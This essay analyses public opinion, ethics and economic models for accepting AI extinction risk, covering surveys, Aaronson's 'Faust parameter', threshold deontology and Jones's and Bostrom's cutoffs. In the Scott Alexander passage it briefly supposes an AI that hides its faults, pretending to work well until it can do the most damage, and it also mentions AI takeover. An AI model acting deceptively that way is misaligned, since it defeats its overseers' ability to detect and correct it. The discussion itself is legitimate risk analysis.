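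The debunking argument undermines intuitions that utilitarians rely on if it applies to every belief with an evolutionary origin. A narrower version that applies only to judgments that respond to something irrelevant, such as the force of a push, can spare those intuitions, but it has to be made separately for each intuition.

The narrower version barely applies to AI, because the risk of extinction involves no push and no identifiable victim. If people react strongly only to violence at close range, they should be too calm about AI, so their alarm needs another explanation. The wish to live longer also evolved, so a critic can't dismiss the fear of extinction as a product of natural selection and then count extra years of life as an obvious benefit.

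A different debunking argument draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found in the 1980s that people most fear technologies whose risks seem dreadful, unfamiliar and outside their control. How much people like a technology also affects how they judge it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, note that earlier research consistently shows people tend to think useful technologies are safe and risky ones are less beneficial. Because a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, this tendency makes overall impressions of AI a poor guide to its benefits or its risks.

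Their own study compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts on 71 possible developments in AI. The experts saw lower risks and larger benefits, and they also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a development overall. The experts' greater knowledge might explain their lower estimates of risk, but it doesn't obviously explain why they gave risk less weight. Some features that make a risk feel dreadful, such as its potential to kill huge numbers of people who have no control over it, may also make the risk worse.

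### Feelings and large numbers

Intuition has a much worse record with quantities. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. Some read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Critics noticed that the researchers had also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the total, so participants may have thought of all three as small. Even so, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average by only a tenth, an example of what psychologists call scope neglect, the failure to value something in proportion to its size.

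Slovic thinks something similar happens with human deaths, and he calls it psychic numbing. In a 2007 experiment with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein, he paid people $5 to complete a survey and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read about Rokia and also saw the statistics gave $1.43, so learning that millions of others were hungry made people less generous to her.

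In an earlier study, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. Participants seemed to care about the share of victims saved, which made each life count for less when more people were in danger.

These are clear failures, but they don't explain why people refuse to gamble on AI. Scope neglect makes people react too weakly to huge losses, so correcting it should make extinction seem worse. And if everyone shares both the risk and the benefit, the number of people drops out of the calculation.

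Misjudging small probabilities is a more promising explanation. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, people treat a 1% chance of a loss roughly like a 4% chance, and they mind losses about twice as much as they value equal gains. Together these tendencies raise the break-even gain at a 1% risk from five months to three or four years. That is still far less than the 20 years that half the Australians turned down.

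People can also reason sensibly about extinction with some practice. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people choose 100 times between two lotteries. The safe one paid a penny half the time. The risky one had a 5% chance of causing "extinction", which ended all further earnings, and otherwise gave an even chance of ten pence or nothing. After extinction, players kept their earlier winnings in one version and lost them in the other.

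When players keep their past winnings after extinction, the best strategy is to play safe for 56 rounds and then take risks until the end. A risky choice earns about 4.25 pence more on average than a safe one, but it reduces expected future earnings by 5%. It becomes worthwhile once those earnings fall below 85 pence, with about 44 rounds left. Players took more risks towards the end, though nearly half of them were already choosing the risky lottery around round 50. When extinction also wiped out past winnings, only 10% did so at that point, and choices over the whole game were very close to the best strategy. Although players risked only a few pence, they understood that extinction is worse when there is more to lose.

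### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

Some people who reject a gamble on AI may never have weighed it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term taboo trade-off for an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. In a study he and colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. But when he had to choose between two sick children, they thought better of him for taking his time.

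Asking people what risk of extinction they would accept for a longer life invites the first kind of reaction. If Häggström is right that an average person would name no percentage, the reason may be that the person thinks the question itself is improper. In that case, the refusal is weak evidence of how the person compares the outcomes.

This reaction has a sensible purpose. An official who is known to consider selling transplants may eventually sell one, so citizens have reason to want officials who won't consider it. But the reaction also makes people's answers depend on how someone describes the benefit. Twenty more years of life sounds like a luxury that no decent person would sacrifice other people's lives for. If the same AI were described as curing cancer, people would see a choice between some lives and others, and Tetlock's participants admired careful thought about choices like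 that.

### What risk people would accept from AI

Few surveys ask people to weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that researchers have rarely measured public preferences about AI regulation against the trade-offs. Noetel's survey is one exception, since it names both a probability of catastrophe and a benefit.

Noetel also found that 80% of his respondents would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Someone with 40 years left to live would not live to see AI that was delayed by 50 years. If she cared only about her own lifespan, and the catastrophe would kill her, accepting that delay to avoid a 5% risk would make sense only if she expected AI to add less than about two years to her life. Many respondents therefore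 either care about people who will live after them or expect little from AI. They may also doubt that anyone will achieve the reduction in risk described in the question, since only 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

Most other recent polls measure worry, which doesn't necessarily imply support for a ban. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 American adults, most of whom worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought it could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs.

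Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. People who reject a risk may therefore be willing to accept it on different terms, and Noetel's question didn't include a safer way to get the same benefit.

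Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a popular comparison with planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, noting that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from any of them. Planes and reactors support the point because safer ones already exist. Drugs are a weaker example, since a patient with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept a treatment with a 10% chance of killing her. Whether AI is more like a plane or a cancer drug depends on what it could offer and whether waiting would make it safer.

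People's stated views on extinction also fit poorly with their priorities. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a June poll of 3,008 American voters. Of those polled, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues. Coleman and colleagues found a similar gap for extinction from any cause. When asked about it in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority, but when another group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, just below law and order.

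The researchers also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it deserved the highest priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese respondents. These figures are hard to reconcile with refusing a 1% risk for 20 more years of life. But the choice about longer life involves creating a danger to gain something, while the priority question is about when preventing a danger should come before everything else, including healthcare. Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent one. They may also doubt that extra spending would do as much good against extinction as in a hospital.

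Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds by asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Answering this first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how people would divide resources between preventing extinction and other issues. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values, and most passed the practice questions. Trained participants gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did, and their median estimate of its probability was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

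People may have been weighing likelihood and harm sensibly, or their priorities may not depend on the numbers they give. If those numbers have little influence on their priorities, a percentage in a survey is weak evidence of what people would accept. Answers also depend on the form of the question. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated that 66% of Americans would call extinction from AI "not at all likely" when choosing from a verbal scale, but when a later survey asked for a percentage, the median was 15%.

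People take some account of severity. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and about 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks separately for likelihood and impact. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. They could distinguish likelihood from impact, even if most people don't multiply them.

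### Which intuitions look like errors

An intuition looks like an error when it responds to something the person agrees is irrelevant, or hardly responds to something she agrees is important. Scope neglect is the clearest example. Nobody who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds believes that saving another 198,000 is worth only $8. Giving less to Rokia because other children are also hungry is the same kind of mistake. So is ranking catastrophes without thinking about the future, at least for anyone who changes her answer when reminded of it. Correcting these mistakes mostly increases the weight given to extinction.

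The aversion to physical force is partly an error too, but in Greene's trapdoor case, which involves no such force, 37% of participants still didn't approve of killing the man. They may think it is wrong to use one person's death as a means of saving others, and nothing in the experiment is a reason to dismiss that view. The belief that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves seems even more reliable, because it becomes more common when people think about the future. The belief that nobody may impose a risk of extinction without consent doesn't depend on any of these mistakes either.

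Anyone willing to cross Häggström's street is wrong to refuse every risk of extinction, however small. It is harder to say whether refusing a 1% risk in exchange for 20 more years of life is also an error. Known biases about losses and small probabilities could account for three or four of those years. Concern for future generations, a side constraint, or doubts about the offer could account for the rest, and we can't distinguish these explanations using the survey. To call the refusal irrational, a critic would have to show that people accept the risk once they understand the odds and believe in the benefit.

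## People who calculate only part of the time

Unlike the Australians in Noetel's survey, Scott Aaronson has explained at length what risk he would accept from AI and why. Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, draws on calculation, a historical comparison and his own temperament. Many people reason about AI in this mixed way, but few put a number on the risk they would accept.

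### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, a post from February 2023, Aaronson responded to people who wanted language models withdrawn from public use. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. The name comes from the legend of a scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own figure might be as high as 0.02. The answers he had in mind included the true quantum theory of gravity and proofs of two famous mathematical conjectures, the Riemann hypothesis and P≠NP.

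How reckless a 2% risk is depends on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, a 2% risk of death shortens each person's expected life by a little under ten months, and a curious person might well accept that to learn why anything exists. But an existential catastrophe would also take away the future. Häggström quotes a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A 2% risk to all of them is an expected loss of 200 trillion lives, which is a lot to accept for knowledge.

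Some readers mistook Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. One early commenter understood it as a limit but saw a contradiction, because he thought no reasonable person could put the risk from AI below 30%, so someone with a 2% limit should oppose it. Aaronson explained in his next post that 2% was the highest risk he would accept and that he had not yet made a prediction. He then predicted a risk of about 2% as well.

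The risk Aaronson would accept is that of any existential catastrophe, but his forecast covers only extinction in which the AI race plays a central part. He put the chance of some existential catastrophe this century well above 2% even before AI, and he expects AI to have some part in any catastrophe because it will have a part in everything. Someone could be willing to accept the same risk as Aaronson but want AI stopped because they forecast a 30% risk.

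Häggström uses the term more broadly, for whatever probability of human extinction from AI a person finds acceptable. He interprets Aaronson's 2% as the risk Aaronson would accept in exchange for being rescued from other dangers. The term originally referred only to the risk a person would accept in exchange for knowledge, and someone who would accept no risk for knowledge might accept a large one for rescue.

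### Arithmetic, analogy and attitude

One of Aaronson's reasons is that AI might save humanity, and here he comes closest to an expected-value calculation. He was a pessimist about climate change, war and the survival of democracy long before he worried about AI, and he wants to see whether AI can help. He thinks the AI race is about as likely to play a central role in saving humanity as in destroying it, or perhaps more likely. If both chances are 2%, they cancel out, so humanity is as likely to survive with AI as without it, and it also gets answers to the great questions. He therefore favoured going ahead, with "extreme caution".

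The result, however, depends on the difference between two small, guessed probabilities. If the chance of destruction were 5% and the chance of rescue still 2%, AI would add three percentage points of risk, more than Aaronson would accept in exchange for all the answers. He grants that any defence of his estimate might end in "made-up numbers with no further justification".

He also proposed a simpler calculation. By early 2023, a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He asked whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until the harm reached at least 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Since road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, that limit is roughly a dozen deaths a year. This is a strict standard for ordinary harms, but it gives no protection against a danger that kills everyone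 the first time it occurs.

Aaronson suggests that people who want to stop AI may be as certain, and as wrong, as the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He says he thinks constantly about those activists, who feared meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and he has never read of one who had any doubts. He argues that by making reactors slow and expensive to build, they forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and so helped cause climate change.

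Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, agrees with him about nuclear power. He says ethics boards have also caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by delaying good research for fear of a handful of deaths in bad research. But he thinks people may still judge a case on its own details. If Osama bin Laden opened a supervirus laboratory and protested that exaggerated fear of progress has always killed more people than progress itself, it would be fair to object because of who he is and what the laboratory makes. For AI, Alexander points to how it could fail. Other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage.

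Alexander sees the weakness in his first reply. The opponents of every technology may have a story about why that technology is the exception, so he adds a separate argument against betting everything at once. But the first reply is better than he allows, because the antinuclear activists feared accidents and leaks, which are familiar kinds of failure, and none of them thought a reactor might hide its faults on purpose. The history is also less one-sided than Aaronson's example suggests. Thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and the United States largely avoided this harm because one official, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug.

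So the nuclear case is a good reason to consider the harms of delay, but it can't establish how large those harms are for AI. Aaronson himself takes a modest lesson from it. He allows that the warming from fossil fuels could turn out to have prevented an ice age, and he refuses to endorse anyone's detailed predictions for the coming decades, hopeful or grim.

He says an attitude of curiosity and wonder is central to his wanting language models to exist. For a million years humans could hold a conversation only with each other, and now they can also talk to language models. He also refuses to fear a mind merely because it is cleverer than he is. He calls this loyalty to clever outsiders his emotional answer.

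Part of that loyalty rests on a factual claim. Many people who fear AI accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Aaronson thinks this is wrong in practice, because education has tended to improve people's goals along with their abilities, and he jokes that he believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". His favourite evidence is the Second World War, which he says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists. One war is weak evidence, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. Still, if the claim is true, it lowers the probability that a very intelligent AI would kill people. It belongs in the estimate of that probability, and someone who has already counted it there can't use it again as a reason to tolerate a higher risk.

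Curiosity alone doesn't lead to Aaronson's conclusion. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) describes curiosity as part of his identity as a scientist, but his doubts about AI brought on a personal crisis. He considered becoming an anti-AI activist, or taking his book on neural networks offline. Nielsen suspects that people's instincts about such dangers come from thousands of hours of training in a particular field. He thinks many economists have little feeling for how much power is hidden in the physical world, while physicists have a poor feeling for scarcity. If he is right, how calm or alarmed someone is about AI depends partly on what they studied, and other people have no reason to defer to that reaction without an argument.

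### When the answers began to arrive

Aaronson, who gave the best-known number in this debate, soon played down his ability to settle such questions. In *Quips are what I've got*, he wrote in the spring of 2023 that he had no belief system for deciding whether AI progress should pause, and that he mostly had jokes, metaphors and an effort to do right on smaller questions. He added that anyone who disliked the post could treat it as an April Fools' joke. In an interview with Daniel Filan published that April, he said he dislikes giving forecasts because science has advanced by looking a little way ahead at problems people can solve, and hardly ever by predicting the whole shape of the future.

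Aaronson has since moved towards caution. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post on the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Soares, he was still much less confident of doom than they are. He doubted the orthogonality thesis and suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI takeover. But he was convinced that governments should be more careful, and he wished he had reached that view earlier. In September 2026, after an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem about the flow of fluids, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson 2026) that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. He credits events for the change, saying that people now need to believe only the front-page news, not extrapolations.

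One of his prizes arrived two months later, on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the proof took 17 million lines of code in a language for checking logical consistency, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) asked how much longer anything that people take for granted would last. P≠NP was still open four days later, when Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was 96% confident that it is true and wondered whether a proof would come in a day or a year. He prayed that the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his children would be glad to live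 in.

Faust makes a single bargain in the legend, whereas humanity is getting its answers from AI one at a time, and it will keep the proof of the Riemann hypothesis whatever happens next. Someone who would have accepted a 2% risk for the full set of answers should, other things equal, accept a little less risk for those that remain. Other things aren't quite equal, because the proof also makes it more credible that AI can find the remaining answers, when in 2023 nobody knew whether it could find any.

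The proof is also relevant to the risk. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes Yudkowsky's view that people had named this theorem more often than any other challenge as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that can be tested, including improving AI itself. Aaronson had made the connection in 2023, when he offered the consolation that an AI clever enough to be terrifying would surely be clever enough to prove deep theorems.

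### Häggström's mixture

Häggström also calculates part of the time, but he reaches a far more cautious conclusion. He takes seriously the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk, but he won't call such a risk forbidden on that ground alone or say how large a benefit would justify it. He also doesn't add future generations to strengthen his case. He thinks there are good reasons to count them, but considers it an impractical detour when AI threatens to kill everyone now alive by 2030.

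He does not disclose his own Faust parameter, but says the present risk is far above it. He places the burden of proof on the developers, who should show convincingly before each release that the risk is small, and he thinks they have utterly failed to do so. This position is workable without an exact figure while the risk is so far above any limit he might set. If a developer could show that the risk was one in 10,000, he would have to say much more precisely how much weight he gives the calculation.

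### Rules for when to stop

Neither man has a general rule for when a calculation should decide a moral question. Philosophers and others have proposed several rules that could serve a sometimes-utilitarian, a person who lets utilitarian calculation decide some moral questions but not all. Such a rule is useful only if it applies before anyone knows the result of the calculation. Otherwise, the head of an AI company could trust the calculation whenever it favours a release, appeal to some higher purpose whenever it doesn't, and so release every model.

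The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare described two levels of moral thinking in a 1981 book. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and not endangering others, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they reason as utilitarians, with as much information as they can get, to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare was a utilitarian who thought people should live mostly at the intuitive level, because they seldom have the time or the facts for a proper calculation and easily skew the result in their own favour.

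Hare's reasons for calculating and his reasons for not calculating both apply to AI. The principle against endangering people conflicts with the principle of helping the sick, and neither developed to deal with choices about extinction. These are conditions in which Hare would turn to critical thinking. But the available information is poor, and many of the people doing the calculations stand to become very rich, and in those circumstances he would tell them to stick to their principles. He accepted that philosophy can't determine when to switch from principles to calculation, because that depends on how far each person can trust her own judgment and character. An AI developer who trusts his own judgment and character will therefore switch early.

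The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different objection, that one person can't easily keep the two levels apart. If a woman regards her horror at gambling with extinction as a habit that usually produces good results, she has less reason to heed it when her calculation favors the gamble.

Threshold deontology is more definite about when to calculate. Defenders such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore hold that side constraints bind people until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, but he might be allowed to if it would save a million. Anyone who sets the threshold beforehand knows exactly when to calculate, but defenders of the view rarely set one, and any number they chose would look arbitrary.

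The legal theorist Larry Alexander has argued that a fixed threshold would also have odd effects. Suppose killing an innocent person is allowed only when it saves at least 1,000 lives, and 999 people are trapped in a mine. Rescuers may not kill someone to free them, so all 999 die. If one more person wanders into the mine, the rescuers may kill, and all 1,000 live. Anyone who wanted to save the 999 would have a reason to lure a stranger into the mine.

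Many people who oppose the gamble on AI will calculate expected value for road safety but refuse to when everyone's life is at stake. Threshold deontologists do the reverse, keeping to the rule in small cases and weighing the consequences when the stakes are enormous. The stakes with AI are as large as any, with extinction on one side and an end to most disease and ageing on the other.

Some versions of the view raise the threshold in proportion to the harm done, which gives a stricter answer. Say that killing one person is permissible only if it saves more than N others, and that AI will either kill everyone, with probability p, or save everyone from an early death. Treating a chance of killing as the same fraction of a killing, the gamble is permissible only when

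1 − p > N × p, which means p < 1 / (N + 1).

If N is 1,000, the highest permissible risk is just under 0.1%. A limit of 2%, like Aaronson's, corresponds to an N of 49. Many deontologists would object to converting risks into fractions of killings, but a threshold stated in lives can't be applied to a risk without some conversion of this kind.

Yudkowsky is known for telling people to "shut up and multiply", but he too has a rule that limits calculation. In a 2008 essay he argued that the end does not justify the means among humans, because human brains are "corrupted hardware". People who seized power in the past often sincerely believed they were doing it for the good of the tribe, and natural selection favoured that belief because power helped them to have children. So a person's conclusion that breaking an ordinary moral rule would benefit everyone is weak evidence that it would.

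A founder's conclusion that his project is worth the risk can be weak evidence that it is. Suppose half of all dangerous AI projects are worth their risk. Founders of the worthwhile projects conclude that they should go ahead 90% of the time, and founders of the others do so 60% of the time, since they too would gain money and fame. A founder's conclusion that he should go ahead then raises the chance that his project is worth the risk from 50% to only 60%.

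Yudkowsky's rule does better than Hare's on the advance test, because people can usually tell before they calculate whether an act would break a familiar moral rule and increase their own power. It applies well to the head of an AI company but is less useful to a voter, who gains no special power from either answer. It also assumes that people agree on the moral rules. Hardly anyone had to ask the whole world's permission for earlier technologies, so a developer may deny that proceeding without it breaks a rule.

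The rule can also be awkward for opponents of AI. In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce an agreement, which is different from one person cheating for the common good. But officials who are sure that a strike will save the world are prone to the same human errors of judgement.

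### Weighing several views at once

Other methods have no point at which a person stops calculating, because they always give the calculation some of the weight but not all of it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described one of these methods, cluster thinking, in 2014. He contrasted it with sequence thinking, in which a person builds one model of a decision, puts her best guess into each step and accepts the result. In cluster thinking, she looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one favors, and limits the weight of each according to how much she trusts it.

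The important difference is that cluster thinking limits the weight given to any one calculation. At a 2% risk, an AI that adds 1,000 years to every life raises each person's expected remaining life by 979 years, and one that adds 10,000 years raises it by about 9,800. In sequence thinking, the case for the second AI is ten times as strong, so a doubt large enough to block the first may not block the second. In cluster thinking, the calculation favours both AIs but gets the same limited weight each time, so a wild guess in one step can't outweigh common sense, the record of past technologies and expert opinion.

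Aaronson's reasoning looks much like this. In 2023 he had a rough calculation, a historical analogy and a conviction about intelligence, all of which favoured going ahead, and he trusted none of them completely. His case also shows the main weakness of this approach, which is that nobody else can tell how much weight he gave each reason, or whether he would have given the calculation more weight if it had been the only one in favour. The reasons may also overlap, as his view of intelligence does with his forecast, so that one belief is counted twice. And a limit that excludes wild guesses will also exclude a correct calculation whose result is extreme.

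Cluster thinkers could decide beforehand how much weight to give the expected-value calculation and each of their other perspectives. They still would not know whether they would follow the calculation, since that also depends on which option the other perspectives support.

Moral uncertainty is a more formal version of the same problem. A person may be unsure which moral theory is true, just as she may be unsure whether it will rain. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one proposal, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, she estimates how good or bad it is according to each theory, multiplies each estimate by the probability that the theory is true, and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. This is the expected-value formula with moral theories in place of outcomes.

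The theory with the highest stakes can dominate this apparently fair compromise. Hilary Greaves and Ord showed in 2017 that, as the number of lives at stake grows, the method pushes people towards the choice that total utilitarianism or a close relative of it recommends, even if they think those theories are probably false.

The decision about AI is an example. Suppose AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and would otherwise give everyone now alive 1,000 extra years. On the person-affecting view, the gamble gains about 7.8 trillion years of life. On the total view, it also puts at risk the 10¹⁶ people who might otherwise live. If each would live 73 years, the expected loss is 14,600 trillion years. A person who gives the total view a probability of just 1% has to count 146 trillion of those years against the gamble, nearly 19 times the gain. She would reject the gamble if she gave the total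 view any probability above about one in 1,900.

This assumes that a year of life has the same value on both theories, that humanity faces no other danger of extinction and that AI would do nothing for later generations. If AI would protect them from some greater danger, the total view could favour the gamble just as overwhelmingly. Either way, her choice follows from a theory she thinks is 99% likely to be false.

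Side constraints cause the opposite problem. If one theory treats gambling with other people's lives as infinitely wrong, any chance that the theory is true, however small, is enough to rule out the gamble. If the constraint has a finite weight instead, somebody has to choose that weight, and the choice may determine the result. In both cases the person is still calculating, but with more things in the sum.

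In 2009, Nick Bostrom proposed limiting this domination with a "moral parliament", an idea he credited Ord with helping to develop. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates debate, bargain and vote. A theory with a 1% probability gets one delegate in a hundred. She can trade her votes on other issues for support on the one she cares about most, but she can't dictate the outcome by claiming that the stakes are astronomical.

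Imagine 100 delegates voting on a motion to build the AI now, at a 2% risk. The 45 who count only people now alive vote for it. The 35 who hold that nobody may impose such a risk without consent vote against it, as do the 20 total utilitarians, so it fails. These 55 could then pass a long delay. To stop majorities from ignoring everyone else, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes in fact wins. The 55 then have a reason to offer a shorter delay and a public vote, and the 45, who know that about 60 million people die every year, have a reason to accept.

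This comes closer to what many people want from a compromise, but the result depends on rules that nobody has settled. The order of the motions can change the outcome. So can counting two similar theories as one party or two, if the rules give parties any advantage beyond their seats. A person also can't know beforehand whether the calculators will win, because the parliament is imaginary and she has to guess what its delegates would agree to. If they can't agree, some default has to apply, and the side it favors can get its way by stalling. That side is the 45 if the default is to keep building, and the other 55 if it is to halt.

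## How much extinction risk the published models accept

Even if only people who calculate expected value made the decision, they would still disagree about how much extinction risk from AI to accept. Under one set of published assumptions, a 97% risk is worth taking, while under another, any risk above 0.28% is too high. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much a year of life is worth compared with extra wealth, and about whether AI would make people live longer.

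### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a benevolent planner who decides how long to run a dangerous AI. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and there is a fixed chance each year that everyone dies. When the planner switches it off, the growth and the danger stop, and the survivors permanently keep their higher living standard.

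How much extinction risk the models accept depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ (gamma). If γ is 1 (log utility), doubling a person's consumption halves the value of the next dollar, and every doubling adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter, and utility can never rise above a fixed limit, however rich the person becomes.

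The planner also has to compare consumption with survival. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so Jones takes a year of life to be worth six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because additional goods matter less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

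Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it also brings an expected loss of 1% of a year of life. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today, so that loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption. The planner should therefore continue until this ratio reaches ten, when the loss equals the gain. With log utility, the ratio is 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it reaches ten when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years of 10% growth. Humanity's chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

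If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the loss in the first year is worth 12% of consumption and the gain only 10%, so the planner never starts. The planner starts only if the risk is below about 1.7% a year, whatever the value of γ. Jones describes his 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk from AI precisely enough to know whether it is above or below that threshold.

With γ at 2 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. The planner therefore stops after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. With γ at 3, the total accepted risk is about 2%.

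People with different incomes would also accept different levels of risk. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. A planner who uses the average person's ratio would therefore accept less risk than poor people would and more than rich people would.

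### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Jones's second model has a single decision, whether to launch AI, and all the risk comes at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which launching is worthwhile, both if the death rate stays at 1% and if it halves.

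| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, halving the death rate matters far more than infinite consumption. On the scale where a year at today's living standard is worth 6, a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7, and ordinary growth would eventually supply most of that gain anyway. Each extra year of life adds at least 6, with no such ceiling on the total. Halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26%, so faster growth accounts for only three percentage points of the 29%.

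Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", because dying of cancer and dying because of AI are equally bad for the individual. In later slides, Jones (2025) remarks that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television, but they do need more years to enjoy what they have.

By that reasoning, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Carlsmith's urn argument implies the same. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this equivalence and that rejecting it could lead to lower cutoffs.

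He also assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it in 50 years anyway, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth drops from 29% to about 20%. AI would still have a large benefit in that case, because it would bring this progress 50 years sooner.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but increases it if AI also lengthens life. In his main results, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births. When he lowers this rate to −0.45%, with γ at 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

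Part of that 91% comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. To show that this is unimportant, he gives a second example with a fixed number of births each year, no discounting and a doubling of life expectancy. The cutoff there is 50%, which is still very high but far below 91%.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom at first counts only years of life, leaving wealth aside. He compares developing AI to risky surgery because refusing an operation can also be fatal, and he prefers this to his critics' comparison with Russian roulette.

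He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The general condition is

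x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

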